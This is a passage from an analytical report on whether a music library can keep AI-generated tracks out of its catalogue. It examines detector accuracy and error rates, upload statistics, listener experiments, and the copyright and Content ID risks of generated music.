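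This suggests that the classifier detects traces it was trained on and labels a track "human" when it finds none. A flag is then fairly good evidence that a track went through a decoder. A pass may only mean that the classifier found no familiar traces, yet Audiio's promise depends on passes being correct.

The classifier also did poorly on unfamiliar decoders. When trained on one decoder at a time, it usually recognised others from the same family, but its accuracy on different families was almost always close to zero. Further training on the altered audio or the new decoder restored high accuracy. The researchers concluded that detectors need regular updates, like antivirus software, because there will always be some alteration or generator that a detector hasn't been trained on.

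*The AI music arms race* (2025) used 10,000 human recordings and 20,000 generated ones. According to Dugelay and colleagues, it found that simple alterations to the audio badly weakened every detector tested, including a commercial one sold by IRCAM Amplify. Musicians and editors process audio all the time, so an alteration isn't necessarily an attempt to evade detection.

Dugelay and colleagues, two of whom work at Deezer, tested older detectors on newer music. They used 5,000 tracks each from Suno version 5, an older version of Suno, and Udio, along with human recordings for comparison. They reported F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only when a detector catches most generated tracks and flags few human ones. The classifier trained on the *SONICS* songs scored 0.965 on the older Suno and 0.360 on version 5. Their other figures imply that it caught nearly all of the older Suno tracks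 and fewer than a quarter of the version 5 tracks. Nobody had retrained it for version 5, so the comparison is little evidence of how a well-maintained detector would perform, but a library that bought a detector and never updated it could see a similar drop.

The researchers also tested the method based on decoder peaks. It scored 0.998 on unaltered tracks from Suno version 5 and 0.008 after a single common alteration. Their own detector is designed to recognize the shape of the whole pattern, even if an alteration has moved it. It scored 0.986 on the same altered tracks after training on similar examples. A different alteration reduced its score to 0.279, though the researchers think adjusting the cutoff could recover some of the loss. The detector also worked only for the three generators in its training data.

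A detector could instead look for features of the music itself, as in *Beyond Artifacts* (2026). These features might remain even when a developer replaces its decoder. But human songs with predictable chords and tidy verses could look more like generated music than other human songs do.

### Partly generated tracks

Most of these tests used tracks that were either all human or all generated. A song that a band records over generated drums is harder to classify, and a detector's score for it can easily mislead people. Afchar and colleagues warn that their classifier's output is not a "percentage of AI content", so a score of 60% doesn't mean that a machine made 60% of the track. The "half fake" songs in *SONICS* combine real lyrics with generated music, so they don't test detectors on a human recording with one generated part.

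*From Audio Deepfake Detection to AI-Generated Music Detection* (2024) lists partly generated music among the field's open problems. Two papers from the summer of 2026 address this problem. *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026) is about finding the generated parts in a mix, and *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) is about estimating what proportion of the parts are generated. Either method would be more useful to Audiio than a single score, because a library could then ask a band about its drums, for example, instead of rejecting the song.

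SubmitHub gives separate "pure" and "hybrid" scores and combines them, giving more weight to the analysis of the sound's frequencies. The company says a hybrid score of 85% or more often means someone made the track in Suno and then changed it slightly, while a lower score is a sign that people were involved. It treats these as working rules and expects to revise them.

Detectors could also flag the work of musicians who use AI tools. Every artificial copy in the experiment by Afchar and colleagues was a human performance that had passed through a decoder. If a singer cleans up her recording with software that rebuilds the audio in a similar way, a detector could correctly find a decoder's trace, and the library could wrongly conclude that a machine made a song she wrote and sang herself.

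### How many generated tracks are arriving

Deezer has published the longest series of figures on AI-generated uploads. The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) puts the share at roughly 10% of daily uploads in January 2025, when Deezer started counting, and 18% that April. By January 2026 it was 39%, or 60,000 tracks a day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports 44%, or almost 75,000 tracks a day, in April 2026.

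AI-generated tracks passed half of new uploads to Deezer on the busiest days in June, when Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) put the number at 90,000 a day. The Next Web described this as more than half of the month's uploads, a broader claim than Deezer made. The latest figures, in Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), are almost the same, with nearly 90,000 tracks a day in October and more than half of uploads on peak days. The growth may have slowed, or Deezer may have repeated its summer figures.

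Deezer's totals are hard to reconcile with the daily rates it has published. It counted more than 42 million AI-generated tracks between January 2025 and August 2026, and 13.4 million in 2025. That leaves about 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026, or nearly 118,000 a day, well above any of those rates. Deezer may have found some of the tracks it counted in 2026 by checking older uploads, or the two totals may count different things.

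TIDAL's figures suggest that other services may well face a similar flood. *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (Kielty, 2026) reports that SubmitHub ran its detector, SH Labs, on more than a million songs released in July 2026. The detector classed 23.2% as entirely AI-generated and another 15.3% as containing generated audio that people had "modified or processed" (Mixmag Asia, *AI detected in 40% of music released in July, study reveals*, 2026), for a total of 38.5%.

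Kielty calls all of this music "AI-generated" in the headline, which is too strong for the second group. Some of those tracks may be human songs with one generated part, and others may be Suno songs with small edits. The total also probably understates AI use, because the study tested for generated audio and might not count a song with AI-written lyrics or AI mastering. Kielty doesn't explain how SubmitHub chose the million songs, so it is unclear how well they represent everything released that month.

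The study also found that 31% of AI-generated songs came from people who had tagged them as not AI-generated. Detector errors probably explain only a small part of this. SubmitHub says a third party found its detector 99.4% accurate, and that about 11% of recent uploads reached the detector's 85% threshold. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.6% of human-made tracks, those tracks would be only about 5% of the flagged uploads. Some people may have misunderstood the question, but many were probably hiding their use of AI.

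Audiio is unlikely to receive generated tracks at anything like Deezer's rate, because it recruits its musicians and a music library pays nothing for faked plays. Deezer found that up to 85% of plays of fully generated tracks in 2025 were faked to collect royalties. But when generated music is rarer, a larger share of the tracks a detector flags are flagged by mistake.

### What the error rates mean for a library

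Suppose a detector catches 99% of generated tracks and wrongly flags 1% of human-made ones. If a platform receives 1,000 submissions, of which 400 are generated, the detector flags 396 of the generated tracks and 6 of the 600 human-made ones. The platform might reject flagged tracks automatically because almost every flag is right, but this would also reject the 6 human-made tracks.

Now suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 tracks are generated. The detector catches nearly all of them but also flags about 10 of the 980 human-made tracks. The detector is as accurate as before, but a third of its flags are now wrong because there are many more human-made tracks to flag by mistake and far fewer generated ones to catch.

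Let p be the share of submissions that are generated, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human-made tracks that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are wrong is:

f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + dp]

With p = 0.02, d = 0.99 and f = 0.01, this is 0.0098 ÷ 0.0296, or about 33%.

Detectors differ widely in accuracy. Deezer says its tool catches about 99.8% of generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 0.01% of human-made ones. At the other extreme, the *SONICS* classifier caught about 23% of tracks from Suno version 5 and seems to have wrongly flagged about 6% of human recordings, assuming half the test tracks were human-made. The table applies all three sets of rates to 1,000 submissions.

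| Detector | Generated tracks | Missed | Human-made tracks flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed 99% detection, 1% false positives | 400 | 4 | 6 | 1.5% |
| Assumed 99% detection, 1% false positives | 20 | Fewer than 1 | About 10 | 33% |
| The rates Deezer claims | 400 | About 1 | Fewer than 1 | Under 0.1% |
| The rates Deezer claims | 20 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 | Under 1% |
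| Out-of-date classifier | 400 | About 307 | About 36 | 28% |
| Out-of-date classifier | 20 | About 15 | About 60 | 93% |

With the out-of-date classifier and 20 generated tracks, a pass is very weak evidence that a submission is human-made. It lowers the chance that the submission is generated only from 2% to about 1.6%.

If Deezer's figures are right, Audiio could keep its promise almost perfectly for fully generated tracks by licensing Deezer's detection tool, which has been on sale since January 2026. But the figures come from the company selling the tool. Deezer also needs example data before the tool can detect music from most new generators, though it reports progress in doing without such examples. It reduces errors by tagging whole albums, which would not help a library that receives one song at a time.

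Accuracy claims from different companies are also hard to compare. *ArtifactBench* (2026) warns that tests with the same name can use different lists of files, and that a detector's training data may overlap with the test. Its own controlled set has 828 tracks from 13 sources of generated music and two types of human music. A library comparing detectors with claimed accuracies of 99.4% and 99.8% would need to know whether both were tested on the same tracks.

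Audiio could measure false positives itself by running a detector on its early catalogue, which had over 3,000 songs in 2020, years before services like Suno became widely available. Any flag on one of those songs would almost certainly be a mistake. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 30 of them, while one as accurate as Deezer claims its own is would probably flag none. The test might miss mistakes caused by newer AI production tools, but it would be cheap to run, and Audiio could publish the result.

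### Evidence beyond the detector

Because a false positive can seriously harm a musician, Dugelay and colleagues recommend that platforms use scores as one signal for a human reviewer rather than as the only basis for enforcement. EmuBands runs a detector on every release but weighs the result alongside human review, and may ask the artist for more information. MusicHub calls its score a risk indicator and sends releases with higher scores to its content team.

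Listening alone often won't show whether a song was generated. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully generated music, while Deezer's detector found at least one such track in the libraries of nearly 57% of new subscribers. An experienced reviewer may do better, particularly if she knows the musician's earlier work, but she will usually need to see how the musician made the song.

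A project file, the saved session from the musician's recording software, is often the best evidence because it can show separate takes, edits and abandoned ideas. Stems, the separate parts of a recording, are weaker evidence by themselves because software such as Audiio's own Elements can extract them from a finished recording. MusicHub relies mainly on video, and written statements and screenshots are not enough. The singer or player must face a phone camera and perform the part without backing music, and the sound must be unedited. MusicHub may also request MIDI files, which record notes as instructions to an instrument, and artists can add stems or a filmed tour of the project.

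MusicHub gives artists seven days from a rejection to ask for a review, and deletes the evidence within 48 hours of its final decision. Seven days could be too short for a songwriter whose touring drummer has the only copy of his session, but the review gives her a chance to prove that the detector was wrong. SubmitHub admits that it may sometimes make mistakes but won't consider requests for exemptions, even from people who wrote the lyrics or composition themselves.

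An appeals process would take Audiio little work. If the company still adds between 50 and 100 songs a week, as it did early on, a 1% false positive rate would produce about one mistaken flag every week or two. Someone could call each musician and look through the song's session files with them before deciding.

Reviewing only flagged tracks misses the generated tracks that pass the detector. To check for those, Audiio could ask a random sample of musicians for project files, whatever their tracks' scores. If it checked 100 accepted tracks and found that people had made all of them, it could be about 95% confident that less than 3% of its catalogue was generated, assuming the files were genuine. A larger sample would give a tighter limit. Musicians might resent the extra work, but a random check would insult them less than an accusation.

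Contracts can address AI use that neither software nor a video reveals. Audiio could require each musician to state who wrote the song, who performed it and which AI tools they used, to keep the project files for several years, and to repay Audiio if the statement turned out to be false. The producer with the re-recorded song could still lie, and no detector would catch him. But if one of the musicians he hired told someone where the tune came from, he would owe Audiio the money and probably lose his place in its catalogue.

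## Whether audiences hear or mind the difference

Even if Audiio could keep all generated music out of its catalogue, this would matter little to a film's audience unless people respond to such music differently. That depends on three things: whether listeners can identify generated music, whether it moves them less when they don't know its origin, and whether they value it less once they do. Read's claim that AI can't bring emotional truth to a project is mainly about the second. Testing whether viewers can identify a generated track wouldn't settle that claim, because they could feel less without noticing the track was generated, or notice and still be moved.

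### Identifying generated music by ear

The best-known figure comes from a survey that the polling company Ipsos ran for Deezer from 6 to 10 October 2025. Wendel reports that 9,000 adults in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan heard three tracks, two of them fully AI-generated, and that 97% could not tell which were which. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three were rock, and the human-made one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

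Deezer's announcement doesn't define failure. If participants had to classify all three tracks correctly, one in eight would have passed by guessing. If they had to pick out the human-made track, as The Independent described the task, a third would have. Only 3% passed, which is much worse than chance in either case, so an inability to hear any difference wouldn't explain the result. Perhaps many people answered "don't know" and Ipsos counted that as failing, or perhaps the clips misled them, since a 55-year-old recording can sound odd beside two new ones. The survey is good evidence that generated rock can pass for human, but with three clips, the exact figure depends heavily on which ones Deezer chose. Deezer also sells a detector, so it benefits when people doubt they can identify generated music by listening.

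Listeners also misjudged individual tracks in another experiment. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025) asked people which of two calm instrumental pieces a person had composed. Only 14% got it right, and 80% took the human piece for AI. With an upbeat pair, 57% were right.

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) used a wider range of music in *Echoes of Humanity*, playing pairs of songs to 308 listeners in June and July 2025. The generated songs were ones that Suno users had posted on Reddit, and the human-made songs came from a collection that predates Suno. When songs were paired at random, listeners who named one of the two as generated were right 53% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When the two songs were similar, they were right 66% of the time, or 75% if the songs had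 lyrics. These percentages exclude answers of "both", "neither" or "can't tell". If those answers are counted as wrong, only about a third of all answers were right.

People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music services. Listeners most often cited the voice or the words to explain their choices. Someone watching a film usually has fewer clues, because she hears one track with nothing similar to compare it with, often without singing and while paying attention to something else. The Reddit songs also date from February 2025 or earlier, before Suno released version 5. Very few viewers would probably notice if a filmmaker used generated music today.

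### Music set to video

Audiio's customers use music in videos, and few researchers have tested AI-generated music in that setting. The most relevant experiment appears in *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media* (Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez, *PLOS One*, 2025). In spring 2024, 88 people, mostly in a university laboratory in Barcelona, watched 14 clips of up to 23 seconds, including a wildlife scene, a film trailer and an ice cream advert. One group of 29 heard excerpts from film scores. Another 29 heard music that the generator Stable Audio had made from detailed prompts about each clip's content and mood. The other 30 heard music that Stable Audio had made from simpler prompts, based only on emotional ratings. The researchers didn't tell participants where the music came from.

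| Average result | Film scores | Generated, detailed prompts | Generated, simple prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How positive the emotion was (1–9) | 5.44 | 5.39 | 5.48 |
| How arousing it was (1–9) | 4.93 | 5.40 | 5.56 |
| How well the music fitted the video (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.76 | 3.43 |
| How familiar the music seemed (1–5) | 3.31 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Pupil diameter (mm) | 4.20 | 4.37 | 4.31 |

The generated music and the film scores did not differ significantly in how positive the emotion was, or in how far viewers agreed on which emotion a clip conveyed. Viewers found the generated music more arousing and the film scores more familiar. Music from detailed prompts fitted the videos best.

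The bodily measurements are harder to interpret. Pupils widened more with generated music. Fišer and colleagues think this may mean the music took more effort to process, but wider pupils can also be a sign of excitement. Skin measurements suggested that the group with detailed prompts was the least aroused, yet its members rated their own arousal higher than the film-score group rated theirs. Blink rates differed significantly only between the two generated-music conditions.

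All these differences are less certain than they look. Each person watched 14 clips, and the published statistics are consistent with an analysis that treated all 1,232 viewings as coming from different people. If so, the reactions of a few excitable viewers in one group could be mistaken for an effect of the music.

The comparison wasn't quite fair to either side. The film scores weren't written for these clips, and the researchers had ChatGPT pick the excerpts whose emotional ratings came closest to those that ten earlier viewers had given the silent videos. An editor using Audiio would listen before choosing. But the generator was an early version of Stable Audio and got only one attempt at each prompt. The researchers thought the next version, released after they had collected their data, was significantly better.

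The experiment doesn't support Read's claim in the setting that matters most to his customers. It doesn't refute the claim either, because a study of this size could easily have missed small differences, and 23 seconds is long enough for an advert but not for a documentary that builds slowly. Nobody seems to have published a better test, which would give one skilled editor Audiio's catalogue and another a current generator, then show both versions of the same film to people who didn't know which was which.

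### Music without pictures

Some experiments on music alone are more favorable to Read's position. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri played 152 people their calm and upbeat pairs and asked which piece in each pair they preferred and which better produced the intended mood. Overall, 59% of answers named the human piece as more effective and 34% the generated one, but 51% of people preferred the generated music and 43% the human music. Effectiveness matters more than preference to an editor who needs a scene to feel joyful. When the pieces had no labels, only 12% of people thought the generated upbeat track was more effective.

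But that was a single track. The experiment compared two pieces from Myndstream, the wellness music company where Ray Chaudhuri works, with Suno's first attempts at the same briefs in September 2024. In practice, a filmmaker who disliked Suno's first result would generate another.

*Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviews 18 listener studies, including one with a much larger selection of music. In that study, 283 people tried to name the emotion in 32 instrumental pieces, half of them made with Suno. They recognised ecstasy, rage and terror more accurately in the human-made pieces, but there was no significant difference for grief. If lived experience made the difference, one would expect a large gap for grief. Still, as He and Sun point out, recognising an emotion in music isn't the same as feeling it. In another of the studies, 101 people had trouble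 telling generated Japanese pop from human-made, yet rated the human-made excerpts as more emotionally intense. Read's argument depends on this pattern, in which listeners can't identify the generated music but still feel less when they hear it.

The largest of these experiments, reported in *When Music is Made by AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026), had a contrasting result. It tested 1,248 German-speaking people who regularly listen to pop or electronic dance music. Those who didn't know the songs' origin slightly preferred the generated ones and were willing to pay about the same for both kinds.

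Much of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of tracks and generators. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) gave similar prompts to Suno and Stable Audio, and listeners rated Suno's tracks about 0.6 points higher on a five-point scale. Given that gap, a result from one generator is weak evidence about generated music in general, and even weaker evidence about what a model will do in two years. Some evidence suggests that generated music from around 2024 was less intense than human-made music, but none of it supports Read's stronger claim that AI cannot cross the line.

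### What changes when people know

To isolate the effect of believing that music is AI-generated, researchers play everyone the same recording and change only what they say about it. *AI performer bias* (Ansani et al., 2024) did this with piano performances, and listeners liked the music less when they thought an AI was playing. When asked to compare the two versions, they described differences in rhythm, tempo and dynamics, although the audio was identical. A filmmaker who says that a generated track sounds lifeless may therefore be sincere and still be reacting to her knowledge that it was generated.

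Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, tested whether music makes people imagine a story, which is close to the job of film music. They played 300 Americans short piano pieces, half by composers such as Beethoven and Ravel and half by a generator called AIVA, and labelled each piece "Human" or "AI" regardless of its actual source. Listeners imagined a story for 57% of the pieces labelled human and 50% of those labelled AI, and found the stories slightly less engaging when the label was AI. Whether a human or AIVA had actually composed the piece made no significant difference. However, a computer played all of the pieces, so the experiment can't show what a human performance adds.

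Other experiments found no significant penalty. In October 2026, Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues reported in *Moral echoes* on 400 British and American listeners who heard songs adapted from Artlist, a music library that competes with Audiio. The researchers invented a backstory for each song and attributed the song to either a human musician or an AI model. Attributing songs to AI made no significant difference to how much listeners liked them, how beautiful they found them or how moved they felt. When the backstory was neutral, liking was about 4 points lower out of 100 for songs attributed to AI, which could be chance or a small real effect. Learning that a human musician had behaved badly lowered liking by about 8 points.

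PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias* describes an experiment in which pop songs labeled as AI did no worse than songs without the label, and scored higher on positive emotions such as happiness and awe. Genre may explain some of the disagreement. In *AI composer bias* (2022), the label lowered listeners' opinions of classical music but not of electronic music, which they already expect to involve machines.

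Stammer and colleagues tested how people respond to music they suspect is AI-generated. They played 178 people only AI-generated tracks. One group thought the tracks were AI-generated, another thought they came from film soundtracks, and a third thought some were human and some AI, and had to guess which. Average liking was 2.88 out of 5 in the first group, 3.18 in the second and 2.87 in the third, so suspecting AI seems to have lowered ratings about as much as believing the tracks were AI-generated. This result is tentative, because the gap between the soundtrack and AI groups shrank to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between listeners, including their attitudes to AI. Trying to identify AI tracks may also make people listen more critically.

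If the result holds up, it is a good argument for Audiio's promise, because a label that people trust would remove their doubt about whether a person made the music. But it also suggests that the label is unnecessary when listeners aren't thinking about AI. The soundtrack group gave generated music the highest ratings without any assurance that people had made it, presumably because AI didn't occur to them. Most film audiences are in the same position, at least until they start to wonder how the music was made.

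### Paying for a known origin

The German experiment by Friedrichsen and colleagues also measured what listeners would pay. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026), a summary for the website ProMarket, reports that disclosing the use of AI reduced people's willingness to pay and their desire to hear a song again. Pop listeners accounted for most of this effect. In an earlier experiment of theirs, with 425 people and only electronic dance music, disclosure didn't lower ratings.

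Since people who didn't know the origin valued both kinds of song about equally, the drop came from knowing the origin, not from the sound. Similarly, many people pay extra for free-range eggs because of how the hens live, and would do so even if they couldn't taste the difference. A farmer can honestly charge more for that reason, but the higher price doesn't prove that the eggs taste better. The German results support selling human-made music to people who care where it comes from, but they don't support Read's claim about what the music itself brings to a project.

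It is also unclear how far the results apply to video. The participants decided what to pay to hear a song, whereas a film's audience doesn't pay for the soundtrack separately and rarely learns how it was made. The filmmaker knows the music's origin and pays for the licence, but none of these experiments asked filmmakers to choose between licences. An advertising agency might pay more for human-made music simply because it fears embarrassment if the public finds out that a soundtrack was AI-generated.

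That fear has some basis in what people say. In the Deezer survey, 80% of respondents wanted clear labels on fully generated music, and 40% of streaming users said they would skip such a track without listening. But in Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's experiment, even participants who strongly opposed AI in music preferred the generated piece two-thirds of the time, often because they didn't realise it was AI-generated.

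### Epidemic Sound's survey of creators

On 28 May 2026, five weeks after announcing its plan to offer generated audio, Epidemic Sound published a survey that seems to support Audiio's position. *AI is changing how creators work* (2026) reports that 83% of creators say human-made sound "drives stronger emotional connection" and 75% say human-created content is becoming a premium. The research agency Sapio questioned 3,000 professional creators in Britain and the United States in March and April.

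The sample is large, but it consists of creators, who are the wrong people to survey for a claim about audiences. A creator can see how many viewers watched a video to the end, but unless she has also tried it with different music, she can only give an opinion on how they would have reacted to the change. The survey also didn't include any listening, so its results can't separate the sound of human-made music from the appeal of the words "human-made", which the label experiments suggest can matter by themselves.

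Epidemic Sound also had a commercial reason to publish these answers, and a company that commissions a survey can influence which questions the agency asks and choose which answers go in the headline. The announcement doesn't include the full wording of the questions. People tend to agree with flattering statements, so professional creators may readily agree that human creativity is worth more than ever. Of the creators surveyed, 82% also said that AI enhances creativity when people use it responsibly.

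The survey is more useful as market research, because professional creators are the people who subscribe to music libraries. Of those surveyed, 75% said that disclosing AI use is essential for trust. A creator who believes that human-made music connects better with her viewers has a reason to choose Audiio, whether or not her viewers would notice the difference.

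## Whether human-made music is legally safer to use

Read also told customers they could "license with confidence" because the music was "original and safe". A filmmaker who licenses a track runs four risks. The music might copy an existing song. It might have no owner, in which case a competitor could reuse it for free. A system such as Content ID might claim her video, and a broadcaster or insurer might refuse the finished film. Human-made music is clearly safer on ownership and easier to clear for broadcast. Its advantage on copying is smaller, because people copy songs too, and it offers no protection from Content ID.

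### Who owns a generated track

In the United States, copyright protects only what a human author created. The leading case began when Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register an image and named his AI system as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025 because the Copyright Act requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal a year later. The court did not decide how much a person must contribute for copyright to apply, because Thaler had told the Office that no person contributed to the image.

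In January 2025, the Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that writing prompts doesn't by itself make someone the author of the result, even if they revise the prompts many times. Its reason was that, with the tools then available, users didn't control how the system turned their words into a finished work. For example, someone who asks twice for a sad waltz gets two different melodies.

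People keep the copyright in whatever they contribute themselves. A songwriter who has Suno set her own lyrics to music owns the lyrics, but probably not the melody or the recording. A producer who chooses eight generated loops and arranges them into a track may own the arrangement, though anyone could reuse a single loop. He may also own his changes to the generated audio if they are creative enough. Musicians who use AI to master a song they wrote and performed keep all their rights. The Office decides borderline cases individually, and courts don't have to follow its report.

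Hunter Hillman, head of product at the technology company Daydream, argues in Hypebot's *Why AI Song Generators Don’t Grant Copyright* (2026) that the design of song generators makes the problem worse. A user types one prompt and receives a finished file, so she has no record of rejected takes or changed settings that might show authorship. Suno assigns its rights in a song to paying subscribers but doesn't warrant "that any copyright will vest in any Output", so a subscriber may receive all of Suno's rights and still have no copyright. Hillman goes too far in concluding that Suno remains the author. Under the rule he cites, a song that no person wrote has no author, and Suno can't change that in its terms.

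Courts in the European Union ask whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation, which a song generated from a single prompt probably isn't. Britain's 1988 copyright act, unusually, gives 50 years of protection to computer-generated works with no human author, and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. Whether that would be the user or the developer is unsettled, and the government has consulted on abolishing the rule. British law also protects recordings without requiring them to be creative, so a generated recording might have an owner in Britain but not in the United States.

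For most filmmakers, the lack of an owner matters less than it seems. A rival can already pay a library to use the same song, and if no one owns the music, the rival can use it without paying. The filmmaker owns her footage and edit in both cases.

AI-generated music is riskier for a brand that wants a tune of its own. Neon Music quotes a warning in Suno's terms that output "may not be unique across users", so a competitor could end up with something similar without copying. An ordinary library licence doesn't solve this. Artlist's *Pro License*, which took effect in January 2026, forbids customers to use its music in a logo or trademark, since that could block other customers from using it. The brand would need to commission a composer and buy the rights.

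Music libraries can use contracts to partly make up for weak copyright protection. When a customer alters an Artlist track with AI, Artlist still treats the track as part of its catalogue and applies the same licence to anything she derives from it. If she adds AI-generated drums, for example, the licence binds her even if copyright doesn't cover them, but it doesn't bind a stranger who copies the drums from her video.

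### When the music copies an existing song

Most of the lawsuits against Suno and Udio are about whether a developer may copy recordings to train a model. A filmmaker who downloads a song from the finished service didn't make those copies, and a ruling that the training was illegal wouldn't automatically mean that every song from the model infringes. The filmmaker is at risk if the downloaded song reproduces enough of a protected one.

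A settlement doesn't make AI-generated music safe to use either, because a label can give up only its own claims. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) shows that rights holders were still divided in September. Suno had revenue-sharing agreements with some of them, and the distributor Believe had become a partner after blocking Suno's music in April. But the publisher Round Hill had sued Suno in August, and the songwriter Jason Isbell and other musicians had just filed a class action accusing it of exploiting artists' identities. It is unconfirmed whether Universal and Sony had settled with Suno by December.

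Deals between labels and developers can also limit what users may do with the songs they generate. Unchained Music's *Music Industry News* (2026) contrasts Udio's "walled-garden distribution controls" with Suno's open distribution. A song that must stay inside the service that generated it cannot be used in a film, even if the training data was fully licensed.

The German cases are closer to a filmmaker's situation because they concern output. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued Suno in Munich in January 2025, alleging that its songs closely resembled hits such as "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". It is unconfirmed whether the court has ruled in that case. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in a separate case that OpenAI had infringed copyright in the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT could reproduce. The court held OpenAI, rather than users who typed simple prompts,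 responsible for the output. That offers some reassurance to a user who unexpectedly receives a copy, but a company that then puts the copy in an advert is publishing it, which is a separate act.

A human composer has one clear advantage in a copyright dispute. Under American law, someone who independently writes the same tune as an earlier songwriter hasn't infringed copyright, and the composer's testimony and drafts can help prove that the work was independent. A filmmaker who generated her track with AI may never have heard the older song, but the model's developer may have trained on it, which makes it much harder for her to argue that the resemblance is a coincidence.

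However, a composer who honestly denies copying may still have infringed copyright. In 1976 a judge found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine" when he wrote "My Sweet Lord". Imitating a singer's voice can also break the law. After Bette Midler refused to sing in a Ford advert in the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The recording was entirely human-made and the agency had permission to use the song, but Midler sued over the voice, and a jury awarded her $400,000.

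Generators can create the same problem for much less money. ElevenLabs' *Eleven Music Model Specific Terms* forbid prompts that misleadingly imitate a recording artist, living or dead. A filmmaker who asks for a slow piano piece without naming an artist or song probably runs a much smaller risk than one who asks for something that sounds like a particular hit. There seems to be no published comparison of how often library tracks and generated tracks infringe, so the size of any difference is unknown.

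Audiio's detection software can't establish that a track is "original and safe", as Read puts it, because it doesn't check whether the track copies someone else's song. Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, has suggested software that would compare a finished song with existing recordings, a tool Unchained Music calls a "robot musicologist". Audiio could use such software on its human-made catalogue too, and it would be a better test of originality than an AI detector.

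### Content ID claims

Content ID doesn't check who made a piece of music or whether a filmmaker paid for it. According to Soundstripe's *The Legal Mechanics of Royalty-Free Music for Commercial Use* (2026), a Content ID claim can send the advertising revenue to the rights holder, block the video in some countries or lead to its removal. Artlist's *Understanding copyright and Content ID claims* adds that platforms may also mute the sound.

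Human-made library music can be more likely to trigger a claim than generated music. Audiio registers its songs, so using one should produce a match. A new generated track usually isn't registered, so there may be nothing for it to match. It could still match if another user has received similar output and registered it, perhaps without the exclusive rights that YouTube requires.

Music libraries have an advantage because they can release copyright claims on their customers' videos. Good libraries also let customers register their channels in advance so that licensed videos don't attract claims. Soundstripe dismisses vendors who only tell customers to file a dispute through YouTube. Audiio offers more help by asking customers to email its support team about mistaken claims, but it gives no deadline for a reply. A filmmaker whose AI-generated track attracts a claim will often have to dispute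 it with YouTube without a vendor's help.

Customers can still lose money while a claim is open. Artlist lifts its own claims once customers add their channel or video to its list of cleared accounts, but it won't repay revenue they lost before then. If a video earns most of its money in its first week, the customer can lose that money even if the claim is decided correctly in the second week.

### How common licensing trouble is

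When Epidemic Sound launched Soundproof, its service for auditing brands' music use, on 18 June 2026, it reported that 56% of surveyed brands had experienced a copyright or takedown issue in the previous two years. It also reported that 83% were concerned their past use of music would not survive a formal audit or legal challenge. Epidemic Sound's *The Content Shift* (2026) adds that 44% relied on informal guidelines or had no clear process for licensing. Sapio Research surveyed 500 British and American brands online in March and April.

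Epidemic Sound commissioned the survey and benefits from making the danger look large, because it sells a solution. Soundproof scans posts by brands and influencers for risky music, and Epidemic Sound then offers replacements from its own catalogue. The survey question covered any copyright or takedown issue, so the 56% could include anything from an expensive lawsuit to a Content ID claim resolved in an afternoon. The 83% measures worry, not how many brands would fail an audit.

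The survey doesn't separate human-made music from generated music, so it can't show which is safer. The lawsuits in the news suggest a more common problem is using music without the right licence. Soundstripe's *Music Licensing Has Changed. Most Brands Haven't Caught Up* (2026) lists Marriott, Chili's, Johnson & Johnson and 14 basketball teams among those sued over music in social media posts. A catalogue of human-made music helps with this only if the customer buys a licence that covers her use.

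It can be easy to misjudge what a music licence covers. In an April 2024 copy of Audiio's *Royalty Free Music Crafted For Creators*, the Creator plan covered personal social media and podcasts but not client work. The Pro plan covered local television and clients with up to 100 employees. The lifetime membership excluded television, streaming services and cinema. A lifetime member who sold her documentary to a streaming service would therefore have needed another licence, even though the music was human-made.

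### Why music supervisors avoid generated tracks

A music supervisor has to show where every piece of music in a film came from. This record, called the chain of title, documents the songwriters' agreement with a publisher, the performers' agreement with a label, and both companies' agreements with the production. Chris Castle, who writes on music policy from the musicians' side, argues in Hypebot's *Why AI Tracks Put Music Supervisors in an Impossible Position* (2026) that AI-generated tracks break this chain. He also says, without giving figures, that people pitching these tracks to supervisors usually misrepresent them, often through invented artist profiles or production libraries with little information about the music's origin.

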